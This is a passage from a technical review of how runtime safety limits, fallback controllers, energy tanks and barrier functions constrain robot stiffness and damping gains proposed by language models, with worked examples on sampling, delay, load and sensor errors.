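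While the robot moves, an optimiser finds the torques within the limits that are closest to those the controller commanded. In simulation, the full method ran at 155 updates a second, compared with 66 for an earlier method that used barrier functions. On a real Franka arm with two moving obstacles, it ran at about 200. When a person pushed the arm towards an obstacle, the arm resisted and stopped before touching the obstacle.

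The method can also handle a bad target. In one simulated test, the target was inside the robot's own body. The arm ran into itself without the limits but avoided the collision with them. Adjusting the gains alone could not have guaranteed this.

The optimiser has to return a result even when the limits conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues make the joint limits and self-collision limits strict, but let the optimiser relax the limit for outside obstacles, with a penalty for doing so. This keeps one source of conflict from stopping the optimiser, but a person counts as an outside obstacle. An engineer using the method near people would probably want a different order of priority, or at least a rule that stops the robot whenever the optimiser relaxes that limit.

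### Falling back to a trusted controller

A simpler response to a dangerous prediction is to stop using the language model's gains for a while. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which a fast but less trustworthy controller normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simpler, trusted controller if the next actions could be unsafe, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable. Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

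This kind of check suits language models because nobody has to verify the language model itself. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, points to a version called Black-Box Simplex, which works with controllers whose internals are unavailable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such checks to complement design-time testing and verification, because realistic systems with learned parts still cannot be completely verified.

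SafeHumanoid's cautious default is a simple fallback, but it has no proof of which states it can recover from, known as its region of attraction. For example, a wall stands 3 cm beyond the 5 kg arm's target, and the fallback is critically damped with a stiffness of 200 N/m. If the fallback takes over as the arm passes its target at 1 m/s, the arm would travel another 5.8 cm before stopping, so it hits the wall. This fallback can stop the arm in time only at speeds up to about 0.5 m/s. A critically damped fallback at 2,000 N/m could do so at up to 1.6 m/s, but it would press ten times as hard on anything that held the arm away from its target.

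The decision module therefore has to switch early, and when the region is small, it often takes control from a model that was working correctly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary switches for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and working out at runtime which region each one covers. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. For an arm, the equivalent would be to keep a soft and a stiff fallback and choose between them based on speed, nearby obstacles and whether people are present.

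### The harness for coding agents

The best recent evidence on checking a language model's choices in software comes from *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied coding agents, language models that control a robot by writing and running programs. Each of the 32 simulated tasks contained an obstacle the robot was not supposed to touch. The agents could use a library of stored skills, and a vision-language-action model for grasping and similar contact.

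The harness, the software around the agent, checks movement in two ways. For travel through free space, the agent proposes a route, and the harness rejects it if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 cm of an obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent then plans again. The harness repeats this check during the movement. For a grasp or release, the harness checks whether an obstacle is within 2 cm of the gripper's position. If so, the arm has to approach from the side farthest from the obstacle, or turn the gripper if no side is clear.

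Xu and colleagues ran every task ten times. They counted a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm.

| Agent | Completed the task | Left the obstacle in place | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without the harness | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with the harness | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the harness | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the harness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

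The prompt already told the agents to avoid the obstacle, and they often mentioned it in their reasoning but still drove into it. Without the harness, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse than GPT-5.5, so a more capable model did not solve the problem. Both checks contributed. With the route check alone, GPT-6 Astra completed 64.4% of runs without moving the obstacle, and with the contact check alone, it completed 39.4%.

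The harness also helped on a real six-joint arm, in tests with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 27.5% of attempts without the harness and 65% with it, and the share of collision-free attempts rose from 45% to 82.5%.

This evidence is indirect for stiffness and damping. The harness limits where the robot goes and from which side it makes contact, but not its gains or how hard it presses. The robot could crush the object it was picking up without failing the collision test. It could also push hard against a heavy obstacle, as long as the obstacle didn't move more than 1 mm. The study does suggest that engineers should not rely on a stiffness limit in the prompt, since similar instructions failed so often.

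Xu and colleagues also compare their results with AEGIS, which puts a barrier function between a vision-language-action model and the robot. AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 17.1% to 68.9% and average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Xu and colleagues say this is because a barrier can block a bad movement but can't propose a better route. The comparison with their own harness isn't entirely fair, because in the harness a coding agent also plans the task. Still, their explanation probably applies to gains too, since a filter can keep a bad stiffness from doing damage but can't work out which stiffness would open a drawer.

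### What prediction permits and what it costs

The main advantage over a fixed range is that the software can allow high stiffness when it is harmless. Suppose an engineer wants a critically damped arm to return at no more than 0.18 m/s after a release. If people may push it up to 5 cm, a fixed maximum has to be about 500 N/m at all times. With a model of the arm, the maximum can instead depend on the displacement:

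K ≤ M·(2.72·v/x)²

where v is the speed limit and 2.72 is the base of natural logarithms. The 5 kg arm may then use 2,000 N/m while it is within about 2.5 cm of its target, and has to soften as somebody pushes it further (worked example). This check needs no optimiser, only the displacement, the effective mass and damping that follows the stiffness.

More ambitious model-based checks can also limit where the arm goes, which neither a fixed range nor an energy tank does. At a stiffness of 200 N/m, a person pushing with only 20 N can move the arm 10 cm and into a shelf, and both methods would allow it.

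For this check, the engineer has to supply a sufficiently accurate model of the robot, and often a map of its surroundings and a force sensor. The check also takes more computation than clamping values to a fixed range, which is a simple comparison. The optimisers in these experiments ran between 125 and about 200 times a second, and the slower step in Safe OnGO-VIC took 0.6 seconds. Jäger and colleagues add that safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth near a limit.

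Combining the three kinds of limit creates further conflicts. Suppose Safe OnGO-VIC needs to raise the arm's stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m to hold it at the 5 cm edge. A fixed maximum of 500 N/m would prevent this. The rise would draw 1.2 J from PaCo-VLA's tank, so a tank that starts with 10 J could supply seven such pushes, ignoring what the damper returns in between. After that, the arm would cross the edge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues face the same conflict in their torque controller. Their analysis gives a condition for passivity, and where it fails, the robot becomes stiff and enforces the position limit instead of preserving passivity.

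An engineer who uses both kinds of protection has to decide which one takes priority when they conflict. If the edge protects a shelf and a person is pushing the arm, it seems better to let the arm cross the edge than to stiffen the arm against the person. If somebody else is standing behind the edge, neither choice is good, and the robot should probably have slowed down or stopped before reaching it.

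## Whether the limits hold under sampling and delay

The limits described so far mostly assume that the spring force changes the instant the arm moves. A digital controller measures the position, computes a force and holds that force until its next update, a few milliseconds later. Sensors and motor drives add more delay. Even a few milliseconds of delay inside the control loop can make a permitted stiffness unstable. A language model can also take a second or longer to return new gains. The arm usually stays stable during that wait, but its gains were meant for an earlier situation.

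### How a digital spring adds energy

Suppose a hand pushes the arm 5 cm from its target at 0.1 m/s and lets it come back at the same speed. The stiffness is 2,000 N/m and the controller updates every 4 ms. The arm moves 0.4 mm between updates, while the controller holds the force constant. On the way out, the force is on average 0.4 N too low because the controller calculated it for an earlier position. On the way back, it is 0.4 N too high for the same reason. The hand therefore puts in 0.02 J less than a real spring would require and gets back 0.02 J more, so each cycle adds 0.04 J (worked example).

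The average error in the force is KTv/2, where K is the stiffness, T is the sampling period and v is the velocity. The error grows with speed, as a damping force does, but it pushes with the motion instead of against it. A digital spring therefore behaves like an ideal spring with a negative damper of KT/2 attached, and something else in the robot has to absorb the energy this adds. *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics* (Zhang, Wang and Forni, 2026) describes the same effect. Holding the command between updates causes a "shortage of passivity" proportional to the sampling period, which the system's damping has to make up for.

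Colgate and Schenkel worked out the exact requirement in 1997 for haptic devices, which are motorised handles that let a user feel simulated objects. For a simulated wall with stiffness K and damping B, the device is passive if

b > KT/2 + |B|

*Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020) gives the condition in this form for positive B. Here b is the physical damping from friction in the device, and B is the virtual damping that the controller computes. In a worked example with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the spring alone requires a physical damping of 1 N·s/m with updates every 1 ms, and 4 N·s/m with updates every 4 ms. Most of the requirement usually comes from the virtual damping.

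### Why more virtual damping is not always safer

It may seem odd that virtual damping makes passivity harder to achieve. The reason is that the controller estimates velocity from the last two positions, so the estimate is slightly old. For an arm vibrating at frequency ω (in radians per second), the requirement is

b > KT/2 − B·cos(ωT)

When the arm moves slowly, the cosine is close to 1 and virtual damping helps. At half the sampling rate (125 Hz for a 4 ms period), the cosine is −1. The arm then reverses direction at every update, so by opposing the previous movement, the controller pushes in the direction of the current one. The condition for two linked robots in *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* contains the same cosine.

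Passivity therefore limits how much virtual damping an arm with little friction can have. Suppose the arm's physical damping is 20 N·s/m and its stiffness is 2,000 N/m. The condition then allows less than 19 N·s/m of virtual damping with 1 ms updates, or less than 16 N·s/m with 4 ms updates. Critical damping for a 5 kg arm at this stiffness is 200 N·s/m, so even with 1 ms updates, the physical and virtual damping together would be only about a fifth of what the arm needs to avoid overshooting (worked example).

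Engineers can often violate this condition without losing stability. *A Planning and Control Framework for Humanoid Systems* (2017) notes that this can happen with haptic devices, and *Stability Boundaries and Motor Performance in Delayed Robot-Mediated Dyadic Interactions* (2025) calls passivity-based methods "notoriously conservative". *Stability Boundary for Haptic Rendering: Influence of Physical Damping*, by Hulin, Preusche and Hirzinger, shows that the passive settings are a subset of the stable ones. But settings outside that subset are not guaranteed to be stable with every passive surface or person, and that guarantee was the reason for choosing passivity. An energy tank whose proof treats the controller as continuous does not restore the guarantee, so the engineer has to check separately that friction compensates for the loss from sampling.

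### Delay inside the control loop

Loop delay, the time from a measurement to the motor's response, has the same effect as a longer sampling period. The force is out of date by half a period on average, plus the loop delay t_d, so the negative damping becomes K(T/2 + t_d). Gil, Sanchez and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Boundary for Haptic Rendering*, studied how damping and delay affect stability. A useful approximation from this area of haptics research is that the device is stable if

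K < (b + B)/(T/2 + t_d)

Virtual damping helps the arm meet this condition because the condition covers only the relatively slow swing of the mass on its spring, not every possible vibration. The ceilings below are worked examples for a total damping of 20 N·s/m.

| Loop delay | Highest stable stiffness, 1 ms updates | Highest stable stiffness, 4 ms updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40,000 N/m | 10,000 N/m |
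| 2 ms | 8,000 N/m | 5,000 N/m |
| 5 ms | 3,600 N/m | 2,900 N/m |
| 10 ms | 1,900 N/m | 1,700 N/m |
| 20 ms | 980 N/m | 910 N/m |

With 10 ms of delay, the highest stable stiffness is below 2,000 N/m. A fixed range with a maximum of 2,000 N/m would therefore allow a stiffness at which the arm's oscillations grow, even if the model, the range check and the filter all worked as intended.

The approximation is good only for short delays, fast sampling and fairly low damping. In the 10 ms example, a fuller calculation for a 5 kg arm puts the limit within 2% of the simple formula. The formula becomes misleading as damping rises, because it implies that more damping always raises the limit. The virtual damping force also arrives late, and a large enough late force pushes the arm past the point where it should have stopped. The next table is a worked example of the damping that keeps an arm stable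 at 2,000 N/m with 1 ms updates and 10 ms of loop delay. It assumes that all the damping is virtual and treats the holding effect as half an update period of extra delay.

| Effective mass | Stable range of damping | Critical damping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 21 to 740 N·s/m | 200 N·s/m |
| 1 kg | 23 to 140 N·s/m | 89 N·s/m |
| 0.5 kg | 27 to 60 N·s/m | 63 N·s/m |

Critical damping is well inside the range for the 5 kg arm but just outside it for the 0.5 kg arm, so software that correctly computes critical damping from the stiffness and mass would make the lighter arm unstable. That arm would be safer at a lower stiffness. The shield therefore needs a minimum damping that rises with the stiffness and the delay, and a maximum damping that falls as the effective mass decreases, in addition to separate ranges for stiffness and damping.

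In admittance control, the measured contact force lags, but the virtual spring need not, because the software computes it. The stiffness of the surface therefore takes the place of K in the formula. PaCo-VLA, for example, accepts force readings up to 0.05 s old. In a worked example with a virtual mass of 5 kg and a damping of 63 N·s/m, a reading that old would allow stable contact only with surfaces softer than about 1,200 N/m. With a fresh reading and 4 ms updates, the limit would be about 31,000 N/m. The age limit for force readings therefore has to be much shorter than the one for images.

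### Whether energy tanks notice the delay

A tank can detect energy added by delay if it counts the energy that actually passes between the robot and its surroundings. *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021) tested this on a robot that copies the movements of a hand-held device. The operator felt a force computed from the difference between the two positions, one of which was delayed. Without the protective layer, the device and the robot began to oscillate out of phase, and the tank level dropped below zero. The team froze the system as soon as the oscillations grew, to protect the hardware. With the layer, both the device and the robot moved smoothly.

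PaCo-VLA's tank would probably also fail to detect this problem, because it deducts energy only when mass or stiffness rises. If the gains stay constant while a delayed force makes the arm oscillate, the tank deducts nothing. It even fills, because the software adds the energy that the virtual damper is supposed to remove. An engineer using such a tank needs a separate limit for delay, or a tank that deducts the work measured at the contact.

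Barrier functions also need an allowance for delay. Safe OnGO-VIC updates its gains every 8 ms. If the loop delay adds another 10 ms, a correction can take 18 ms to reach the arm. At 0.5 m/s, the arm moves 9 mm in that time (worked example), so the software would have to place the edge of the safe region at least 9 mm in front of the obstacle.

### A stable equation that software can make unstable

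Admittance control has another weakness that comes from sampling. The virtual mass, spring and damper exist only as an equation, and the software has to solve it step by step. The simplest method, called forward Euler, works out the damping force from the velocity at the start of each step and applies it for the whole step. With no spring or outside force, the new velocity is

v_new = v·(1 − TD/M)

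PaCo-VLA updates every 4 ms and permits a mass of 0.1 kg together with a damping of 500 N·s/m. For that pair, TD/M is 20, and each step multiplies the velocity by −19. A computed speed of 1 mm/s becomes 6.9 m/s after three steps, or 12 ms. An implicit step instead uses the velocity at the end of the step:

v_new = v/(1 + TD/M)

The equation and gains are the same in both worked examples, but the velocity now shrinks by a factor of 21 at each step, and the motion dies away.

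Forward Euler is stable here only while the damping D is less than 2M/T, where M is the virtual mass and T is the time between updates. At 250 updates a second, a damping of 500 N·s/m therefore requires a virtual mass of more than 1 kg. About 4% of the permitted combinations of mass and damping are unstable when both are measured on linear scales. PaCo-VLA's model outputs the logarithms of its gains, and on logarithmic scales the unstable share is an eighth (worked example).

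The shield would not stop a proposal in this corner. Both values are within their ranges, high damping satisfies the damping condition, and damping does not drain energy from the tank. The recovery rule may even move the gains closer to the corner, because it keeps or lowers the mass while raising the damping.

Whether this is a real fault depends on the integration method, which Cao and colleagues do not name. Their theorem instead assumes that the computed motion obeys the energy balance to within a numerical error ε. An implicit step for the whole equation always meets this assumption with ε equal to zero, but forward Euler can require a large ε. Starting at 0.1 m/s with the pair above, a single 4 ms forward Euler step computes a speed of 1.9 m/s. The kinetic energy rises by 0.18 J, and the software adds 7.2 J to the tank for damping that never took place, so ε would have to be 7.4 J for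 that step (worked example). The theorem would still be true, but its bound would be too loose to be useful.

Cao and colleagues probably either used a stable method or avoided the unstable corner, since none of the 90 real connector trials exceeded a force threshold. An engineer can easily fix the problem by using an implicit step or adding a limit on damping that depends on the mass. Either fix would be easy to state in a paper, and a claim that a shield works for any proposal depends on having one.

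### ImpedanceMimic's ceiling on damping

Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, derive the same ceiling for simulated joints. They trained a policy by trial and error to set the stiffness, damping and target position of 15 joints in a simulated human body, so that it reproduced recorded movements and the forces between the feet and the ground. For a free joint with inertia I and a simulation step h, they prove that the motion is stable only if

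D < 2I/h

K < 4I/h² − 2D/h

The damping limit is usually the stricter one, and it changes during a movement. The ankle joint has to move much of the body while the foot is on the ground, but only the foot, which has far less inertia, once it lifts. Damping that was stable a moment earlier can then make the torque flip back and forth between its limits. In running, the standard fixed damping at the ankle exceeded the damping limit in every frame with the foot off the ground.

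Jammot and Özdil also tested the limit on a single hinged rod that alternately pressed on a floor and swung free, for which the damping limit was 20 N·m·s/rad. Raising a fixed damping from 15 to 25 N·m·s/rad increased the jerkiness of the torque from 1.2 to 15 kN·m/s. But the learned policy behaved well even when they set its base damping to twice the limit.

The policy in that last result could still choose a stable value, because it could multiply the base damping by anything from about 0.37 to 2.7. With a base of 40, that gives a range of 15 to 109 N·m·s/rad (worked example). Jammot and Özdil report that the policy kept the applied damping under the ceiling, so the result doesn't mean that damping at twice the ceiling is stable. Over millions of simulated steps, the policy learned to avoid the unstable part of its range. A language model that picks gains from a prompt has not had this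 training, so the shield should enforce the ceiling. For their own fixed-gain comparison on the human body, Jammot and Özdil capped damping at half the ceiling, which seems a reasonable margin to copy.

The damping ceiling is less of a concern on a real arm under impedance control, as long as the loop has little delay. For a 5 kg arm, the ceiling is 10,000 N·s/m with 1 ms updates and 2,500 N·s/m with 4 ms updates (worked example), both well above any damping in PaCo-VLA's range. Jammot and Özdil note that the electronics in a robot's joints run such loops thousands of times a second. Moving the spring and damper into those electronics is therefore one of the better protections against the effects of sampling.

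SafeHumanoid may already benefit from a faster torque loop. Mahmoud and colleagues describe its impedance control as running 50 times a second. If the torque were computed only that often, each value would be held for 20 ms. At the highest stiffness in their database, 60 N·m/rad, the sampled spring would then act like a negative damper of 0.6 N·m·s/rad, while the damping values go as low as 0.1 (worked example). But the humanoid's motors accept stiffness and damping values directly, so their electronics probably compute the torque much more often, and the 50 Hz loop only updates the targets and gains.

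### Gains that arrive late

The language model's inference delay is hundreds of times longer than the control loop's delay, but it need not make the arm unstable. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends using the model as a slow supervisor above a fast controller that keeps the machine stable. It treats the model's inference time as an ordinary delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps the last value it received.

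Jammot and Özdil's simulations give some support for this arrangement. They delayed the policy's observations by 20 ms without retraining it. ImpedanceMimic still completed 93.5% of the motion on average, because the springs and dampers in its joints kept reacting to the current position. A policy that set joint torques directly completed only 3.3%, since all its corrections went through the delay. The design of the inner loop also matters. With fixed gains, the body completed 65.6% of the motion when the simulation computed damping the simple way, but 84.4% with implicit damping.

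Late gains still cause problems during contact. In another test, Jammot and Özdil made new gains take effect more slowly. A 50 ms lag made little difference, but a 200 ms lag tripled the jerkiness of the torque because the gains trailed behind the contacts. Survival hardly changed, which suggests that a robot with late gains can finish its task but handle each contact more roughly. The 200 ms figure is not a general threshold, because human movement involves faster contacts than most arm tasks.

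The delays in systems that use language models are longer than this. Mahmoud and colleagues call SafeHumanoid's delay of up to 1.4 seconds unsatisfactory for dynamic interaction with people. The camera may also send only one image a second, so if a hand enters the scene just after an image, up to 2.4 seconds can pass before the arm softens. At 1 m/s, the hand could travel 2.4 m in that time (worked example). A slow answer over a working connection doesn't trigger the robot's cautious default, and Mahmoud and colleagues give no time limit after which the current gains expire.

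CompliantVLA-adaptor gets new gains from its model every two movement decisions, which Zhang and colleagues put at about half a second, although they also give a rate of about once a second. They argue that the model's delay affects only how often the gains refresh, because the fast loop still lowers the stiffness when the measured force is too high. The fast loop does have to protect the contact, but they understate the effect of an outdated stiffness. As a worked example, suppose the arm's target moves at 0.1 m/s and passes through a surface while the stiffness is still at the 1,000 N/m set for free motion. The contact force reaches 30 N, the limit in the team's experiments, after 0.3 seconds. The next refresh may not have arrived by then, so the force-based reduction has to handle the whole contact, starting from the free-motion stiffness.

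### An expiry time and what to do afterwards

PaCo-VLA is the only one of these three systems with a published expiry time. Its software discards each of the model's proposals after 0.30 seconds and stops waiting for an answer after 0.20 seconds. It also rejects proposals that contain invalid numbers or no longer match the current task. It then keeps or lowers the virtual mass, raises the damping, lowers the stiffness towards a safe holding value, and pauses the task until a valid proposal arrives.

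Letting the gains expire after 0.30 seconds is much better than holding them indefinitely, but 0.30 seconds is still long compared with contact. The shield runs 75 times in that period, and a critically damped 5 kg arm at 2,000 N/m can complete a release. The information may also be older than the expiry clock shows. The cameras deliver ten images a second, so an image can be 0.1 seconds old when the model receives it. If the model then takes 0.2 seconds and the clock starts only when the answer arrives, the gains can be based on an image taken 0.6 seconds ago (worked example). The clock should start when the camera takes the image. A timestamp from that moment also prevents an older answer from overwriting a newer one.

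The expiry time must suit the model's speed. With a 0.30-second expiry, SafeHumanoid's slowest answers would expire before they arrived. A system that received new gains every half second would use them for 0.3 seconds, fall back for 0.2 seconds and then stiffen again. If somebody held the arm 5 cm from its target while it switched between 200 and 2,000 N/m like this, PaCo-VLA's tank would fall from its starting level to its floor in less than two seconds (worked example). An engineer with a slow model is probably better off starting from a soft setting and accepting a stiffer one only for short, well-understood movements.

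Softening the arm can also be unsafe, because a soft arm can let its load sag. When the robot is carrying something, the fallback should therefore hold the current stiffness, slow the motion and lower the object onto a support. PaCo-VLA's rule of pausing the task and adding damping suits connector insertion, the main task in the experiments, but would need changes for a robot that lifts things.

Cao and colleagues treat the choice of target differently. After a proposal expires, the robot may keep targeting the object or socket that an earlier valid proposal identified, and the software records this. This is sensible for a fixed socket but riskier for an object in somebody's hand, which may have moved.

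### Which protections survive a late value

A fixed range works as well on a late value as on a fresh one, because the check doesn't depend on when or how the model produced the number. The same is true of rate limits, energy tanks and barriers, as long as they run in the fast loop and use current measurements.

Limits that depend on the robot's current state protect better against delay than limits fixed in advance, though neither makes a late value suitable for the present contact. Suppose the model proposes 2,000 N/m for an arm in free motion, but by the time the answer arrives, somebody is holding the arm 5 cm from its target. As in the earlier push-and-hold case, a fixed range, a rate limit and a well-filled tank would all let the stiffness reach 2,000 N/m. A limit based on the current displacement, or on the power the damper is currently absorbing, would keep the stiffness lower.

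A late decrease in stiffness is harder to handle. If somebody leans on a stiff arm and the model takes two seconds to respond, the arm needs a lower stiffness before the model has proposed one. Ranges, rate limits and energy tanks can block or shrink a change, but they can't initiate one. A barrier might help if it limits force or speed, though one that protects a position would tend to stiffen the arm. The robot needs a local rule, such as a force monitor, that softens or stops the arm without waiting for the model.

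Cao and colleagues' simulated tests show how much a shield can do without good information. They compared current proposals with proposals based on deliberately outdated context and with random proposals, using 144 trials for each.

| Source of the proposals | Completed the task | Stayed within the force and passivity limits |
|---|---|---|
| Current images and instructions | 97.9% | 100% |
| Outdated context | 0% | 98.6% |
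| Random values | 0% | 79.2% |

With outdated context, the robot almost always stayed within the limits but never finished the task. This was probably due more to aiming for the wrong object than to late stiffness values, since the test also required the robot to identify the right target. The result for random values is more worrying. The shield enforces its passivity condition whatever the source of the values, so the 30 trials outside the limits presumably involved too much force or torque, and the contact force still depended on the source.

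Du and Chan propose a more general way to reason about wrong or late values. They argue that if the fast controller tolerates bounded disturbances and the model's errors are usually bounded, the whole system should stay close to its intended behaviour. They present this as a template for a proof and call the lack of such proofs the field's main open problem. For stiffness, the template needs an extra condition, because the force error from a wrong stiffness grows with the displacement. A wrong value can also exceed the ceiling set by loop delay, which makes the fast controller unstable, so the argument no longer applies. The engineer therefore has to bound the displacement and show that every permitted combination of gains is stable, including combinations that a well-behaved model would never output.

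A simple improvement would be to attach the measured contact state to each request. If the arm was in free motion when the camera took the image but the force sensor now registers contact, the shield can reject any increase in stiffness, even if the answer is only 0.1 seconds old. Decreases could still go through after the other checks. This rule would catch some values that a fixed expiry time misses, but it requires a force sensor that can distinguish a light touch from noise.

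## Whether the limits hold when the robot or the surface differs from the model

Every limit described so far depends on an estimate of the robot or its surroundings. Energy tanks and barriers use estimates while the robot moves, and a fixed range is based on the arm the engineer had in mind. These estimates are never exact. Many errors only make the motion less precise, but a few let the arm gain energy or cross a boundary while every check still passes.

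### An unexpected load

Suppose the software sets the damping to 200 N·s/m, which is critical for the 5 kg arm at 2,000 N/m, but the arm is holding a 10 kg object, so its effective mass is 15 kg. The damping ratio, D/(2√(KM)), falls from 1 to about 0.58. If released 5 cm from its target, the arm swings about 5 mm past it (worked example). The arm is still stable, and would be with any added mass as long as the controller reproduces the spring and damper, because the damper removes energy whatever the mass is.

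An arm that is lighter than the software assumes can be less safe. The table gives worked examples, all with the same stiffness and damping and 1 ms updates.

| Actual effective mass | Damping as a multiple of critical | Time to return to within 1 mm, without delay | With 10 ms of loop delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 2.2 | 0.4 s | Unstable |
| 5 kg | 1.0 | 0.3 s | Stable |
| 15 kg | 0.58 | 0.5 s | Stable |

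Effective mass changes with the arm's pose, so software that uses one figure everywhere can make this mistake even with an empty gripper.

The object's weight causes more trouble than its inertia. If the software's model omits the 10 kg object, the arm doesn't compensate for the extra weight. In the worked example, it sags by 4.9 cm at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and by 49 cm at 200 N/m, and a fixed range allows both stiffnesses.

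The extra mass affects each kind of limit differently. With constant damping, a rate limit based on Kronander and Billard's condition becomes three times too loose, because the permitted rate is inversely proportional to the mass. An energy tank still deducts the right amount for a rise in stiffness, since ½ΔK·x² doesn't contain the mass. A barrier can fail to keep the arm from crossing an edge. In the earlier example, a person pushed the 5 kg arm towards an edge, and the barrier required it to slow at 1 m/s². If the arm's mass is actually 15 kg, it slows at only a third of that rate. Even if the software keeps recalculating the gains, the arm ends up about 5 mm past the edge (worked example).

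### Estimating the load during the task

*Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference* (Jaszczuk and Figueroa, 2025) explains how an unknown load compromises passivity. The usual proof assumes that the arm's equations of motion are right, but the load adds a force that they leave out. The arm is then passive only if the uncompensated weight counts as an outside force. If the mass estimate is 1 kg too low and the arm sinks by 10 cm, it gains about 1 J of energy that no person supplied (worked example). The arm can also come to rest in the wrong place, where the controller's force balances the uncompensated weight.

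Jaszczuk and Figueroa's method estimates the load's mass and centre of mass from the torque sensors in the arm's joints. When the torque changes suddenly and then holds steady, the method records 200 ms of data. A small neural network, trained in simulation, gives a first estimate, and a statistical calculation refines it. The estimation took 226 ms on average, which together with the recording makes up the roughly 400 ms they report. Detecting the change also requires about 230 ms of steady torque before the recording starts, so the correction probably arrives about 0.65 seconds after the load does. By then, the 5 kg arm at 200 N/m would have sagged by nearly 6 cm under a load of 1.29 kg, the heaviest in the tests (worked example).

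The team tested the method on a seven-joint Franka arm, with ten trials for each of six loads. The arm returned to its intended position in all 60. The average mass estimates were within 5% of the true mass for the five heavier loads but 27% too high for the lightest, 0.3 kg. For the two heaviest, the estimated centre of mass was about 13 cm off along the gripper's axis, because a load in line with the gripper barely twists it. In a separate test, the arm picked up a 700 g basket and adapted when somebody added 500 g. Without the estimate, it failed to lift the basket.

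This is good evidence that a robot can correct for moderate loads during a task. The correction supports the weight but leaves the rest of the controller's model unchanged, so any damping the software had computed from the old mass would still be wrong. The team found that leaving the rest unchanged reduced the risk of instability from overcompensation.

The method can also mistake a person for a load. The detector registers a load when it measures a steady, mainly vertical force with no more than 2.5 N to either side, and a person leaning on the arm can produce such a force. The arm would then push back with the same force and keep pushing for a moment after the person let go. Jaszczuk and Figueroa report that the arm corrected itself after release in their tests, but they list the confusion as a limitation. A simple safeguard would be to accept a new load only immediately after the gripper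 closes on something.

### Friction compensation that adds energy

Friction takes energy out of the arm, which helps passivity but makes the arm less accurate. With 5 N of friction and a stiffness of 200 N/m, the arm can stop up to 2.5 cm from its target (worked example). Engineers therefore often use the motors to cancel friction. *FACTR* (2025) describes a system for controlling a robot by hand that compensates for three kinds of friction: static friction, or stiction, which holds a joint at rest; Coulomb friction, which is constant once the joint moves; and viscous friction, which grows with speed.

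Noohian, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorless Four-Channel Control Architecture Using Inverse Dynamics Modeling for Human-Scale Bilateral Teleoperation*, had less success modeling friction. They tried several friction models on two WAM arms, one that an operator moves and one that copies it, and found none satisfactory. Compensating for stiction and Coulomb friction added energy and made the system less passive, so they compensated only for viscous friction.

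Even a small error in friction compensation can add energy to the arm's motion. As a worked example, if the real Coulomb friction is 5 N and the software cancels 6 N, the extra 1 N pushes the arm in the direction it is already moving and adds 1 J for every metre of travel. At speeds below about 1.6 cm/s, this push is stronger than the force from a damper of 63 N·s/m. Noohian and colleagues don't report how much energy their compensation added, and they limit their claim to the conditions they tested. The system in *FACTR* uses all three kinds of compensation, so the problem may depend on the hardware and on how well the friction model fits.

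A fixed range can't prevent this, because the stiffness and damping never change. PaCo-VLA's tank wouldn't detect it either, but a tank that measures the energy passing through the contact could. PaCo-VLA's tank would also fail to detect an oscillation caused by delay.

Accurate compensation can also cause trouble by removing physical damping that a sampled controller needs. If the joints provide 10 N·s/m of damping and the software cancels 8 N·s/m, the remaining 2 N·s/m is less than the 4 N·s/m that the spring alone requires at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m with updates every 4 ms (worked example).

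### Sensor errors

A force sensor could read 2 N too high because someone attached a 200 g tool without entering it in the software. Under admittance control with a stiffness of 200 N/m, this error shifts the arm by 1 cm. PaCo-VLA's ranges also allow a stiffness of zero with a damping of 5, and this combination meets the damping condition. With those gains, the same error makes the arm drift at up to 0.4 m/s (worked example). The energy proof still holds, because the false 2 N enters it as an external force.

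For a barrier, the dangerous error is a force reading that is too low. In the edge example, the person pushes with 30 N. If the sensor reads 25 N, the software raises the stiffness to about 590 N/m instead of the required 720 N/m. The arm then doesn't slow down at that moment, although the barrier requires a deceleration of 1 m/s² (worked example).

Noise in the velocity measurement can fill an energy tank. The software adds D·v² to the tank, which is never negative, so the errors don't cancel out. With damping of 200 N·s/m and typical noise of 2 cm/s, a motionless arm would appear to dissipate 0.08 W. At that rate, PaCo-VLA's tank would refill from its floor of 0.5 J to 10 J in about two minutes (worked example). If a person were holding the arm still, its stiffness could then rise further even though the tank should have run out. Ignoring speeds below the noise level would mostly fix this,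 but it would also leave some real dissipation out of the tank.

With good sensors, the effect of noise can be small. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* attributes most of the small passivity violations that remained in its contact tests to sensor noise, such as noise in the filtered velocity. Acceleration is harder to measure. Noohian and colleagues had to scale their acceleration signal down to 25% because the raw signal made the arms unstable.

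### Motors and transmissions

In the spring-damper equation, the motor's force acts directly on the arm, but real transmissions flex. A series elastic actuator is designed to flex, with a physical spring between the motor and the load that softens an impact before any software can respond. Mehta and Losey (2025), in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*, work out which gains preserve passivity when the analysis includes this spring.

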